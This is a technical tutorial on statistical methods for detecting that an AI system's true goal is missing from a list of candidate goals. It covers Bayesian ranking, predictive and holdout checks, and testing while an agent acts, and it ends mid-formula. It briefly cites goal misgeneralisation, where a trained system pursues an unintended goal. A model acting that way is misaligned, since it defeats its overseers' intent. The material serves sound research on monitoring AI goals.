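# Detecting that an AI system's true goal is missing from the list of candidates

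## What a goal hypothesis predicts, and why ranking cannot refute a whole list

Goal inference means working out what an agent is pursuing from what it does. Psychologists study how people infer one another's goals, and roboticists use goal inference so that machines can learn what their users want. AI safety researchers apply it to trained systems because training shapes a system's behaviour without producing a written statement of its goal. The procedure is usually much the same in all three fields. Researchers list goals the agent might have, work out what each would lead it to do, and keep the goal whose predictions best fit the observed behaviour.

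Ranking candidate goals produces a winner even when the right goal is not on the list. A *goal hypothesis* is a claim about what a system pursues, stated precisely enough to predict its behaviour. The *candidate set* contains all the goal hypotheses under consideration. A *missing goal* is the case in which no member of the candidate set is, or closely approximates, the system's true goal. Detecting a missing goal requires testing the candidate set as a whole, which ranking cannot do.

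### From a goal to a prediction

A goal by itself predicts very little. A robot whose goal is to put a cup on the table may take any of several routes, and it may fumble. Predicting its actions also requires a reward function, which scores each available option by how well it serves the goal, and a model of choice, which turns those scores into probabilities of action. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) treats understanding other people's actions as running such a model backwards, inferring a goal from the actions of a roughly rational agent. Their later paper, *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009), gave the idea its usual name. The engineering counterpart is inverse reinforcement learning, which recovers a reward function from an expert's behaviour. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) introduced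 a version that produces a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single best guess.

The model of choice that most of this work shares is the Boltzmann choice rule. If r(a) is the reward of option a, the agent picks a with probability

P(a) = exp(β × r(a)) / Σ exp(β × r(a′)),

where the sum runs over all the options a′ that are open to the agent. The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the agent picks what its goal favours. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows the best option takes up more and more of the probability.

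The odds of choosing option a over option b are exp(β × (r(a) − r(b))). They depend only on the difference in reward, so adding 10 to every reward does not change them. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so a value of β is meaningful only once the scale of the rewards is fixed. A testable goal hypothesis therefore has to specify the rewards, their scale and β together, and when its predictions fail, any of these may be wrong.

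For choices that unfold over many steps, researchers replace r(a) with Q*(a), the total reward the agent could collect by taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) lists this version among the most common behavioural models in the field, and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses it as the standard model.

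### Bayes' rule over a finite list

Suppose the candidate set holds K goals, g₁ to g_K, and each has a prior probability P(g) from before anyone saw the agent act. The priors sum to 1. After a record of behaviour D, Bayes' rule gives each goal the posterior probability

P(gₖ | D) = P(D | gₖ) × P(gₖ) / Σ P(D | gⱼ) × P(gⱼ),

where the sum in the denominator runs over the K listed goals. The likelihood P(D | g) is the product of the probabilities that the choice rule, under goal g, gives to the choices the agent actually made.

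The denominator makes the K posteriors sum to 1, so at least one of them is 1/K or more, whatever the agent did. An unlisted goal has a prior of 0, and its posterior stays at 0 whatever the evidence, because zero times anything is zero. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, describe this as the basic limit of a reasoner that learns only by Bayes' rule, since it can come to believe only what it already partly believed.

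The division also discards information. Any factor common to all the likelihoods cancels, so the posterior is the same whether the candidates predicted the data well or all gave them a million times less probability. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) notes that its own method needs only the likelihood ratio between any two reward functions. These ratios are enough to rank the candidates, but they don't show how well the best one fits in absolute terms, which is what one would want to know if the list might be incomplete.

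The exception is when every candidate gives the data a probability of exactly zero, because Bayes' rule then divides zero by zero and the posterior is undefined. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015) construct such a case in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*. One hypothesised type of player always plays A and another always plays B, while the real player switches between the two at random. Once both actions have appeared, each type gives the record a probability of zero. The data refuted the assumption that the player keeps to one type, even though both types were on the list.

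The Boltzmann rule comes close to such strictness when β is very large. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) explains that in this limit only the options with the highest reward have any appreciable chance of being chosen, so each observed choice becomes a constraint that the true reward function must satisfy. If no goal on the list met all the constraints, the list would be refuted. But a single slip by the agent would also eliminate its true goal. A finite β allows for such slips, but it gives every option some positive probability under every candidate, so no finite record of behaviour can rule out the whole list.

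### An agent, four objects and three wrong goals

Suppose an agent in a room with a door picks one of four objects on each trial. The observers have three candidates for its goal: the red object, the largest object, and the object nearest to the agent. The agent's true goal is the object nearest to the door, which is not on the list.

Each goal gives its favoured object reward 1 and the other three objects reward 0. With β = ln 17, about 2.83, exp(β × 1) = 17 and exp(β × 0) = 1, so the agent picks the favoured object with probability 17/(17 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 0.85 and each of the others with probability 1/20 = 0.05. The agent is fairly reliable, erring in three trials out of twenty on average. With β = 1 it would pick the favoured object just under half the time, and with β = 5 about 98% of the time.

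During training, the same object is always red, largest, nearest to the agent and nearest to the door, so all four goals predict the same choices with the same probabilities. The three candidates therefore have equal likelihoods however many trials the observers see, and if each has a prior of one third, its posterior is also one third. The observers learn nothing about which candidate is right, and because all three predict the choices very well, nothing suggests that a goal is missing from the list.

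Now the observers run 40 varied trials, in which the four properties often fall on different objects. The agent's choices match "red" 18 times, "nearest to the agent" 12 times and "largest" 10 times. (The counts did not have to sum to 40, because one object can have two of the properties or none.) A candidate with m matches has the likelihood 0.85^m × 0.05^(40−m), so each additional match multiplies the likelihood by 0.85/0.05 = 17. With equal priors, "red" is therefore 17⁶ (about 24 million) times as probable as "nearest to the agent" and 17⁸ (about 7 billion) times as probable as "largest". Its posterior probability is roughly 0.99999996, even though it is not the agent's true goal.

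Very different records would have given the same posterior, as long as the gaps between the candidates' match counts stayed at 6 and 8. With 34, 28 and 26 matches, "red" would still have a posterior of 0.99999996, and it would have exactly the number of matches that it predicts on average. With 8, 2 and 0 matches, "red" would again have 0.99999996, although an agent that picked at random would match it about 10 times. In the actual record, "red" should have had about 34 matches but had 18. That shortfall is large enough for a check of "red" on its own to reject it, but the ranking does not show it.

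This agent's choices match the missing goal, "nearest to the door", 34 times in 40 on average. With 34 matches and an equal prior, the odds in favour of that goal over "red" would have been 17¹⁶ to one, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ to one. The odds of 24 million to one in favour of "red" compare only two poor explanations, and they are small next to the odds for the missing goal, which nobody calculated.

### Why more data makes the wrong answer more certain

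One might hope that a false winner would lose its lead as trials accumulate. In general it extends it. To see why, one needs a measure of how far a candidate's predictions lie from the agent's real behaviour. The Kullback-Leibler divergence takes the logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of a choice and the probability that the candidate gives it, and averages this over the choices the agent really makes:

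D = Σ q(a) × ln(q(a) / p(a)),

with q for the true probabilities and p for the candidate's. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to a particular set of hypotheses even when none of them is true. Later work usually describes that set as the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth. In the approximate form that Gelman and Shalizi give, the weight of a hypothesis after n observations is proportional to its prior times exp(−n × (D − D_min)), where D_min is the smallest divergence on the list.

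In the four-object example, the divergence of "red" is 0 on a trial where the red object is also the one nearest the door, because "red" then predicts the right probabilities. On a trial where they are different objects, the divergence is 0.85 × ln 17 − 0.05 × ln 17 = 0.8 × ln 17, or about 2.27. The 18 matches for "red" are the number expected if the two coincide in half of the 40 trials (20 × 0.85 + 20 × 0.05 = 18). The average divergence of "red" is then 1.13 per trial. The same calculation gives about 1.56 for "nearest to the agent" and 1.70 for "largest". "Red" is the closest of the three, and its lead over the runner-up grows by a factor of exp(1.56 − 1.13), about 1.5, with every trial. This produces the 24 million to one after 40 trials, and would produce about 6 × 10¹⁴ to one after another 40 at the same rates.

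The confidence therefore depends on the gap of 0.43 between the first and second candidates, and not on the gap of 1.13 between the first candidate and the truth.

The theorem's conditions matter less here than in statistics generally. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proves concentration near the closest points for much larger families of hypotheses and characterises its speed. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, use examples to show that such families need more assumptions than textbooks usually list. The ordinary law of large numbers is enough for a short list of goals, provided that each goal gives every choice a positive probability and the layouts are drawn at random.

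Ties are a more practical complication, because the posterior may never settle among equally close hypotheses, as an example by Berk shows. Suppose the object nearest the door were the red one exactly as often as it was the one nearest the agent. The log odds between these two candidates would then move up and down in steps of ln 17 with no overall trend. Their typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of trials, so at most times the posterior would give nearly all the probability to one candidate, and occasionally the favoured candidate would change. An observer who stopped at any given moment would probably report a confident result, and a second observer might well report the opposite one.

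Which false goal wins also depends on the layouts the observers chose. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, studied a decision maker who repeatedly acts, sees the consequence and updates her beliefs over a family of models that omits the truth. Her beliefs come to concentrate on the models closest to the truth, given how often she has taken each action so far. In the four-object trials, the layouts correspond to her actions. If the observers had used layouts in which the object nearest the door was mostly the largest one, "largest" would have won instead, and its lead would have kept growing with more trials.

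Closeness in this sense is also a poor guide to new situations, because it compares choice probabilities only on the kind of trial already observed. "Red" and "nearest to the door" are unrelated goals. If we move the red object to the far wall in every trial, the agent will pick it 5% of the time, whereas "red" predicts 85%.

The same failure occurs with real machines. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot arm that learns what a person wants from how she pushes it. She pushes it away because it is too close to her body, but the robot's candidate objectives include distance to the table and not distance to people. Her push also slightly changes the arm's height, so the robot concludes that she wants it closer to the table. Bobu and colleagues point out that tracking uncertainty does not help, because the uncertainty is about which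 hypothesis is correct, not whether any of them is.

Ranking is still useful when the list is good enough. Albrecht and colleagues prove that if an agent's true type is on the list, has a positive prior and does not change, the posterior's predictions eventually become as accurate as one likes. The observer may still never learn which type is the true one, if two types give the same predictions about everything that happens later. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, a survey of methods by which one agent models another, mention a system for a pursuit game on a grid that could perform well without the other agents' true types, as long as its list contained sufficiently similar ones. But the proof assumes that the true type is on the list, and ranking cannot test that assumption. Albrecht and Stone write that even a model with all the probability may be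 "almost arbitrarily incorrect", because it only has to give the observations a probability above zero.

### Model selection and model criticism

Statisticians distinguish *model selection*, which means finding the model that best accounts for the data among several, from *model criticism*, which means checking whether a given model could have produced the data at all, without comparing it to a rival. The distinction owes much to a 1980 paper by George Box, and Gelman and Shalizi have defended it at length against the view that Bayesians should care only about posterior probabilities. On that view, a test without an alternative hypothesis has no place in the theory, because anything we can learn from the data will show up as a shift of probability from one model to another.

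Their reply draws partly on practice. When they modelled how Americans of different incomes vote, they began by assuming that income had the same effect in every state. Graphs of the survey responses against the fitted curves showed that this model did not fit, and the way it failed suggested letting the effect vary by state. The new model showed a much wider gap between rich and poor voters in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never computed the probability that either model was true. A larger example comes from physics. By about 1900, the orbit of Mercury, the photoelectric effect and several other anomalies had made it clear that something in Newtonian physics would have to change, before anyone had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it.

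Gelman and Shalizi concede that criticism can reject any statistical model given enough data, because every model is false in some respect. They want checks that show how a model fails and whether the failure matters for the question at hand. For goals, this means that a small departure from the Boltzmann rule should not count as a missing goal, but the difference between "red" and "nearest to the door" should. A contribution to *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) reports that Gelman himself regards the philosophy behind this approach as underdeveloped. But the argument about the four objects needs only the observation that a ratio of two likelihoods cannot show whether both are far too small.

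Selection treats the candidate set as a closed list. The candidates' priors sum to 1, which assumes, perhaps unintentionally, that one of them is true. An open list contains the goals that somebody has thought of so far, and a posterior computed from it is conditional on one of them being right. Adding a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the listed candidates", does not by itself remove that condition, because the catch-all makes no definite predictions for Bayes' rule to use. Gelman and Shalizi say of their own field that however many specifications they think of, there are always others they had not thought of and cannot dismiss in advance.

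There is particular reason to keep the list open when the system has been trained. Training rewards behaviour, so every goal that calls for the same behaviour in the training situations fits them equally well, including goals nobody has thought of. People also write their lists in terms of features that seem natural to them, but the system may have learned to pursue something else that accompanied those features in training. This happens in goal misgeneralisation, where a system keeps its skills in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one.

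## Predictive checks on recorded behaviour

A predictive check compares what an agent did with what it would have done if a given goal hypothesis were true. *The Posterior Predictive Null* (2021) describes such checks as goodness-of-fit tests adapted to Bayesian models. A hypothesis passes only if it could plausibly have produced the recorded behaviour. Each hypothesis is checked without comparing it to the others, so every candidate on a list can fail.

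### Checking one fixed hypothesis

A check has five steps, shown here for "red" in the 40 varied trials.

1. Fix the hypothesis. "Red", with the same rewards and β as before, gives the red object a probability of 0.85 in every trial.
2. Choose a diagnostic, which is a number computed from a record of behaviour. The simplest one here is the number of trials in which the agent picks the red object.
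3. Simulate replicated behaviour. A computer runs an artificial agent with this goal through the same 40 layouts, and repeats the whole run 10,000 times, say.
4. Locate the observed value among the simulated ones. The simulated match counts centre on 40 × 0.85 = 34, with a standard deviation of √(40 × 0.85 × 0.15) = 2.26. The real agent's 18 matches lie about 7 standard deviations below that.
5. Compute the p-value, the share of simulated records that fit at least as badly as the observed one. In all likelihood none of the 10,000 runs would have 18 matches or fewer. The binomial formula gives the exact probability, about 5 × 10⁻⁹.

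The observers choose in advance the false-alarm rate they will accept, α, and reject the hypothesis if p is at most α. At α = 0.05, they would reject "red" if they saw 29 or fewer matches, which would happen about 3% of the time with an agent that wanted the red object. The p-value is the probability of a match at least this poor if the agent wants the red object, not the probability that the agent wants it.

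In *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*, Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996) consider a plot of the observed value against the simulated ones more informative than the p-value alone. They also let the analyst hold some features of the record, such as the sample size, constant in every replication. In goal inference, the layouts should be held constant too, because the observers chose them, not the agent.

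The candidates "nearest to the agent" and "largest" also predict 34 matches each with their target objects. The recorded counts were 12 and 10, which are 9.7 and 10.6 standard deviations below the prediction. All three candidates therefore fail the check, even though "red" had a posterior of 0.99999996 in the ranking.

We can test a candidate goal by comparing the likelihood of the recorded choices under that goal with the likelihood we would expect if the goal were the true one. If the agent wanted the red object, its choices would have an average negative log-probability of about 0.59 per trial under "red". The recorded choices average 1.72, so they are less probable than "red" predicts. This check measures any shortfall in likelihood that all the candidates share, which Bayes' rule cancels out.

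### Checking a hypothesis with unknown parts

With "red", there was nothing left to estimate. Usually the observers are unsure which goal on the list is right, or how much weight the agent gives to each of several features. The simulation then has to draw these unknowns from some distribution, and the main kinds of predictive check differ in which distribution they use.

George Box's 1980 paper used the prior. In a *prior predictive check* on a list of K goals, each replicated record D_rep comes from

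P(D_rep) = Σ P(D_rep | gₖ) × P(gₖ).

The computer repeatedly draws a goal from the prior and simulates an agent with that goal, producing a simulated record D_rep each time. If T is a diagnostic that is larger when the fit is worse, the p-value is the probability that T(D_rep) ≥ T(D), where D is the observed record.

Averaging over candidate goals can hide the fact that none of them fits the record. Suppose the red, the largest and the nearest object are three different objects in every trial, and the diagnostic is again the number of matches with "red". Simulated agents whose goal is the red object score about 34, and those with either of the other goals score about 2. With equal priors, a third of the simulated records lie near 34 and two thirds near 2. The observed 18 falls in the gap between them, which no candidate goal predicts. But about two thirds of the simulated records have 18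 matches or fewer, so the p-value is unremarkable, although a histogram of the simulated scores would show the problem.

Gelman and colleagues avoid this by letting the diagnostic, which they call a discrepancy, depend on the hypothesis. For each goal the simulation draws, the discrepancy counts the misses for that goal's favoured object in both the simulated record and the real one. The real record then fits poorly whichever of the three goals the simulation draws.

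Rubin (1984), in *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician*, argued that a Bayesian's tools should go beyond specifying one model and applying Bayes' theorem to it. His *posterior predictive check* replaces the prior with the posterior:

P(D_rep | D) = Σ P(D_rep | gₖ) × P(gₖ | D).

The documentation of Stan, a programming language for Bayesian models, treats prior and posterior predictive checks as one procedure, with the prior check conditioned on no data and the posterior check on the observed data. The posterior check is more practical because a vague prior spreads the simulated records so widely that almost any behaviour falls among them, while the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses that somebody would actually use.

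Gelman and colleagues show that the posterior predictive p-value is an average. If pₖ is the p-value of goal gₖ on its own, then

p = Σ P(gₖ | D) × pₖ.

For the 40 trials this comes to about 5 × 10⁻⁹, because "red" has almost all the weight.

### Using the record twice

The posterior predictive check fits the hypothesis to the record and then tests it on the same record. Fitting pulls the predictions towards the data, so the two may agree even if the hypothesis is wrong. This reduces the check's power, which is the probability that it detects a missing goal when the goal is in fact missing.

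Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2024) work through an extreme case in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*. An analyst assumes that some measurements follow a normal distribution with known spread and unknown mean, and uses the sample average as the diagnostic. The data actually come from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that the sample average never converges. With enough data, the fitted mean almost equals the sample average, so the averages of datasets simulated from the fitted model fall above and below the observed average about equally often. The p-value approaches 0.5 for both normal and Cauchy data, because the check only compares the sample average with an estimate derived from it.

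Their remedy is the *holdout predictive check*. The analyst splits the record into D_fit and D_new, uses only D_fit to compute the posterior, and simulates from

P(D_rep | D_fit) = Σ P(D_rep | gₖ) × P(gₖ | D_fit).

The p-value is the probability that T(D_rep) ≥ T(D_new). With this p-value, the probability of rejecting the normal model in the Cauchy example approaches 1 as the amount of data grows. When the model is correct, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in large samples, so a test at level α is calibrated, meaning that it gives a false alarm with probability α. Moran and colleagues prove that the test is calibrated for diagnostics that are approximately normal in large samples, and find by simulation that calibration holds well for some others.

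Their ridge regression example shows the difference in a more ordinary setting. Ridge regression is linear regression with a prior that pulls the coefficients towards zero. Moran and colleagues simulated 50 observations from a model with 100 coefficients, five of them equal to 3.5 and the rest drawn from a standard normal distribution. They varied the prior variance, which controls the strength of the pull, and measured misfit by the average squared residual relative to the variance that the model expects. A large prior variance lets the model overfit, so that it reproduces the 50 observations but estimates the coefficients badly. The holdout check rejected the model only at large prior variances. The posterior check gave p-values close to 0.5 throughout and never rejected it. A prior predictive check also detected the overfitting, but only at larger variances than the holdout check did.

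A reward function with a separate weight for each of many features can fail in the same way. If it has more weights than there are choices to explain, observers can fit it to nearly any record, and only choices they left out of the fitting can show that it is wrong.

Other statisticians had tried to repair the posterior check by recalibrating it. They simulated how the p-value would be distributed if the model were correct, then reported where the observed p-value fell in that distribution. This corrects the false-alarm rate, but Moran and colleagues show that it need not restore any power to detect a wrong model. In the Cauchy example, the original p-value behaves the same way whether the model is right or wrong, so anything computed from it does too. In the ridge regression, two recalibrated versions gave p-values that varied more widely around 0.5 but still failed to reject the overfitted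 model.

The posterior check sometimes keeps some of its power to detect a wrong model. Moran and colleagues also fitted a linear model to 1,000 observations from a non-linear process. The posterior check rejected the model in 12.6% of runs, and the holdout check rejected it in 63.2%.

### The price of holding data out

Holding out trials for testing leaves fewer for fitting the hypothesis, and the test is weaker than one that uses every trial. Suppose the observers test "red" on only 20 of the 40 trials. It predicts 17 matches with a standard deviation of 1.60. At the same rate as before, the agent would have 9, which is 5 standard deviations too few instead of 7. A misfit this large is still easy to detect, but a milder one may be missed. For example, 28 matches in 40 trials give a p-value of 0.012, but 14 in 20 give 0.067. If the hypothesis is completely fixed before anyone sees the record,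 as "red" was, the observers have no reason to split the trials and should test it on all 40.

Li and Huggins (2022) independently developed the same check in *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks*. They call it a single split check and worked out when it has power. If the model cannot reproduce the average value of the diagnostic, the probability of rejecting the model approaches 1 as the record grows. If the model reproduces the average but gets the variation wrong, the power may level off below 1 however much data there is. In one simulation of this second case, the split check's power stayed around 0.9, while the posterior check had almost none.

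Li and Huggins propose a divided split check for such cases. The analyst cuts the record into k parts, runs a split check in each, and then tests whether the k p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be if the model is correct. The check's power approaches 1 even for subtle misfits, but it needs a lot of data. For well-behaved models, Li and Huggins suggest a k of about N^0.49 for N observations. That gives 91 parts of about 110 trials each for 10,000 trials, but only six parts of six or seven trials each for 40, which is far too few to fit and test a model. On 66 historical measurements of the speed of light, the single split check rejected a normal model and the divided check did not.

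How sensitive a check should be depends on its purpose. Li and Huggins point out that an analyst may prefer a single check because it largely ignores small deviations, which are almost inevitable. A single check therefore suits the search for a missing goal, since a candidate that closely approximates the true goal should pass.

How the record is split matters as much as the size of the split. Li and Huggins modelled the delays of flights from New York in 2013. When they held out flights from throughout the year, the model passed with a p-value of 0.626. When they fitted it to the earlier part of the year and held out the rest, it failed with a p-value below 0.001. For an agent observed in several rooms, holding out random trials from every room tests whether a hypothesis fits further trials in the same rooms. Holding out whole rooms tests whether it also fits new rooms, which is closer to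 what observers of a trained system want to know. However, held-out rooms from the training distribution may still lack the same situations that the distribution lacks.

Splitting the data does not always improve detection. In one of Li and Huggins's simulations, the data came in groups of eight, and the model assumed half the true variance within each group. The ordinary posterior check detected this error more often than any of the split checks when the diagnostic measured the upper part of each group.

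Leave-one-out checks withhold much less data. The analyst predicts each observation from a model fitted to all the others and notes where it falls in its predictive distribution, from 0 to 1. If the model is good, these values are spread roughly evenly, but they are not independent, because any two fits share nearly all their data. *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (Tesso and Vehtari, 2026) shows that this dependence weakens as the record grows and strengthens as the model becomes more flexible.

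Standard tests of evenness assume that the values are independent, but here they are dependent, so the tests reject too rarely. Tesso and Vehtari simulated 5,000 datasets for each of six combinations of model flexibility and sample size, always with a model that fitted the truth closely. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a standard choice, rejected the model in at most 0.2% of datasets, which leaves little chance of detecting a real misfit. They propose three tests that allow for the dependence, and the best calibrated gave false alarms in 4.7% to 5.2% of datasets.

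Choices among objects don't fall on a continuous scale, so they need one adjustment. Tesso and Vehtari handle discrete data by drawing a random number from the interval that corresponds to each outcome. For "red", a miss would get a number between 0 and 0.15, and a match would get one between 0.15 and 1. If "red" were the true goal, 15% of the numbers would fall below 0.15 on average. In the 40 trials, 22 (55%) do.

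All these checks are weak against hypotheses that predict too much variation. Li and Huggins find that their single check, with the sample average as its diagnostic, has almost no power when a normal model assumes a larger variance than the data have. Moran and colleagues report that their check did not reject a model that used too few topics to describe newspaper articles, and suggest that vague predictions make a misfit hard to detect. The new leave-one-out tests lose all their power when the data have much thinner tails than the model. In goal inference, hypotheses with a low β predict too much variation. With β = 1, "red" predicts about 19 matches in 40, so the agent's 18 pass easily. Fitting the noise level to the record can therefore let a wrong goal pass the check.

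### Diagnostics suited to goals

A diagnostic can expose a missing goal only if its value under the true goal differs from its value under the candidate. Moran and colleagues give the trivial example of a constant diagnostic, which can never reject anything. The count of matches with "red" is nearly as useless in the training trials, where the red object is also the one nearest to the door. Other features of the same behaviour may still differ between the two goals.

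The end states an agent reaches are the most direct evidence. If a robot tidies a room, observers can compare the final positions of the objects with those that simulated agents leave. The comparison depends little on how clumsily the robot moved. But many goals share an end state, and observers may then be able to tell them apart by the route the robot took.

A natural check on routes is to count the steps the agent took beyond the shortest path to its supposed goal. Under a goal hypothesis with a finite β, the agent should waste some steps, mostly in small detours with no pattern. If the agent reaches the red object every time but keeps passing the door first, its match count will be perfect, but its extra steps will be too many or too regular for an agent whose goal is the red object.

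We can infer how much an agent values a goal from what it gives up to reach it. Suppose a version of the "red" hypothesis assigns a reward of 1 to reaching the red object and a penalty of 0.1 to each step. An agent with that goal should rarely walk more than ten steps for the object, because staying put would then be better. If the recorded agent regularly walks 25, either it values the object more than the hypothesis assumes or it wants something else. A hypothesis that left out the step penalty would not predict how far the agent should walk, so this check could not reject it.

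Behaviour when the supposed goal is out of reach can be even more informative. Suppose the observers lock the red object away. "Red" gives each of the remaining three objects a reward of 0, so it predicts that the agent will choose among them at random. An agent that wants the object nearest to the door will still choose systematically, and the observers can detect this without having thought of the door. They show the agent 12 such layouts twice each and count the layouts in which it makes the same choice both times. "Red" predicts 4 matches out of 12, because two random choices among three objects match one time in three. The real agent would pick its favoured object with probability 17/19, so its choices would match in about 81% of the layouts, or 9 to 10 out of 12. For 10 matches, the p-value under "red" is about 0.0005.

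This diagnostic tests for any patterns in the behaviour that the candidate goal doesn't explain, whatever their source. It is therefore useful for detecting goals nobody has listed, whereas counting matches with a particular property requires someone to think of that property first.

The observers should choose their diagnostics before they look at the record, because with enough diagnostics they can nearly always find one on which a true hypothesis does badly. They can also explore one part of the record for suspicious patterns, then test those patterns on the rest.

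### Rejecting the whole set

The observers test each candidate separately and reject the candidate set only if every candidate fails at level α. If any candidate passes, the record is not sufficient evidence that the true goal is missing.

With 20 candidates this means 20 tests, and one might expect the usual correction for multiple testing. Such a correction guards against chance rejections when any single one of them would raise the alarm. Here a single rejection is not enough. Suppose the true goal is on the list, together with a correct model of how the agent chooses. A false alarm requires every candidate to fail, including the true one, and the true one fails with probability at most α. Hence

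P(every candidate fails) ≤ P(the true goal fails) ≤ α.

This holds for any number of candidates and however strongly their tests depend on one another. Statisticians know the construction as an intersection-union test.

If several diagnostics can each reject a candidate, the observers must correct for the number of diagnostics applied to it. With five diagnostics, they can test each at level α/5, which keeps the probability of rejecting the true goal at or below α. In the four-object example, the p-values of all three candidates are so small that the observers would still reject all three after such a correction.

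The protection reduces the test's power to detect a missing goal. The alarm sounds only if every candidate fails its check, so adding a candidate can never make an alarm more likely, and one vague candidate can prevent it even when all the others fail. A sharp hypothesis may rank first by likelihood and still fail its own check, while a noisier, lower-ranked one passes.

The same logic applies to infinite sets of candidates. Gelman and colleagues describe a brain scan in which a ring of detectors sorts gamma-ray counts into 22,464 bins. Their model allowed any image of the brain without negative values. For the best-fitting image, the total discrepancy between the counts and their predicted values was about 30,000, but chance could hardly have produced more than about 23,000. They could therefore reject the entire family of images without having an alternative model, and then look for the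 cause. They add that a discrepancy of 22,000 or even 20,000 would still have been suspicious, because a model that fits a whole image to the data should come closer than that.

Observers can also test a posterior-weighted blend of the candidates instead of testing each one separately. If the discrepancy measures each goal against its own predictions, the blend's p-value is the posterior-weighted average of the candidates' p-values, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The blend therefore fails whenever every candidate fails, but it can also fail when one candidate passes. Suppose "red" had 29 matches in 40 trials and "largest" had 30, and the observers had started with odds of 999 to 1 for "red" over "largest". The extra match multiplies the odds for "largest" by 17, but "red" still has a posterior of about 0.98. The p-values are 0.030 for "red" and 0.067 for "largest", so the blend's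 is about 0.031. At α = 0.05 the observers would reject the blend, although "largest" is on the list and has passed. The blend tests the observers' current opinion, including their prior, so the separate tests are the right ones for checking whether a goal is missing.

In both procedures the agent has one goal throughout. The observers might also allow it to pursue a mixture, choosing afresh among the listed goals in each trial. This adds a hypothesis for every set of weights, and the enlarged set is much harder to reject. Suppose again that the three candidates favour three different objects in every trial. An agent that pursues "red" half of the time, "nearest to the agent" 30% of the time and "largest" 20% of the time would average about 18, 12 and 8 matches. The recorded counts are 18, 12 and 10. Each of the three goals fails on its own, but this mixture easily passes, even though the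 agent has never pursued any of them.

A compromise between goals has a similar effect. If the agent values redness at 0.5, nearness at 0.3 and size at 0.2, with the same β, the expected counts are about 18, 10 and 8.

Li and Huggins designed their test for such families. Its null hypothesis is that some member of the family, with any parameter values, generated the data. In practice, the observers can fit the weights on one part of the record and test the fitted mixture on the rest. A test on the match counts would probably not reject the mixture, because the weights can reproduce those counts. Comparing choices on repeated layouts would be a better test. The mixture with weights of 50%, 30% and 20% makes the same choice twice in only a third of the layouts, because it keeps changing its goal, while the real agent does so in 73%. If 20 layouts were shown twice each, we would expect 6 or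 7 agreements from the mixture and 14 or 15 from the agent, a difference of nearly 4 standard deviations.

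## Testing goal hypotheses while the agent acts

The checks so far used a finished record of separate trials. Often observers cannot wait for one, because they are watching an agent while it works and want to find out in time to intervene if its goal is missing from their list. Ordinary tests are unreliable here because the agent's actions depend on what happened earlier, and because the observers test the same hypothesis repeatedly as evidence comes in.

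### Dependent actions and repeated looks

Model criticism usually assumes independent observations from one unchanging distribution, and that assumption fails when agents respond to each other. *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2015) gives a small example in which two agents repeatedly choose among three actions. At the first step, agent 1's hypothesis gives agent 2's actions probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. By the fourth step, the probabilities are 0, 0.4 and 0.6, because the prediction depends on everything both agents have done so far. Agent 1 therefore has no fixed set of proportions to compare with agent 2's choices.

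Simulation also becomes harder. A simulated agent whose goal is the red object may turn left where the real agent turned right, and from then on the two are in different situations.

Testing after every trial raises the chance of a false rejection, even when the trials are independent. Suppose an agent wants the red object, and observers compute a p-value from its match count after each trial, rejecting "red" as soon as p is 0.05 or less. A single test after trial 40 would wrongly reject "red" with a probability of about 0.03. With a test after each of the 40 trials, the probability of at least one wrong rejection is about 0.15. Misses on the first two trials would be enough to reject "red", since each miss has a probability of 0.15 and the p-value would be 0.15² = 0.0225.

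When a test is repeated at a fixed level as data arrive, its false-alarm rate keeps rising. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on online experiments, notes that such a test can reject a true hypothesis with 100% probability if the sample may grow without limit. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys in which respondents chose between profiles without regard to the profiles' attributes. Ordinary p-values, computed after every 10 respondents from the 100th to the 2,500th, produced false positives far more often than the nominal 5%. Researchers often check their results repeatedly in this way. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% of whom admitted checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data.

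### Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's algorithm

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy designed a test for interacting agents. It takes one hypothesis about an agent's behaviour, written as a function that maps any history to action probabilities. A goal and a choice rule together define such a function. At each time step t, the algorithm does the following.

1. It adds the agent's latest action to the record of real actions, a.
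2. It computes the action probabilities that the hypothesis gives for the real history, and samples N actions from them. Each one extends one of N simulated records. One further sample extends a reference record, â.
3. It scores every record with several score functions, z₁ to z_K, which measure how well a sequence of actions agrees with the predicted probabilities.
4. It combines the scores into a test statistic,

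   T(a, â) = (1/t) × Σ_τ Σ_k w_k × (z_k(a, τ) − z_k(â, τ)),

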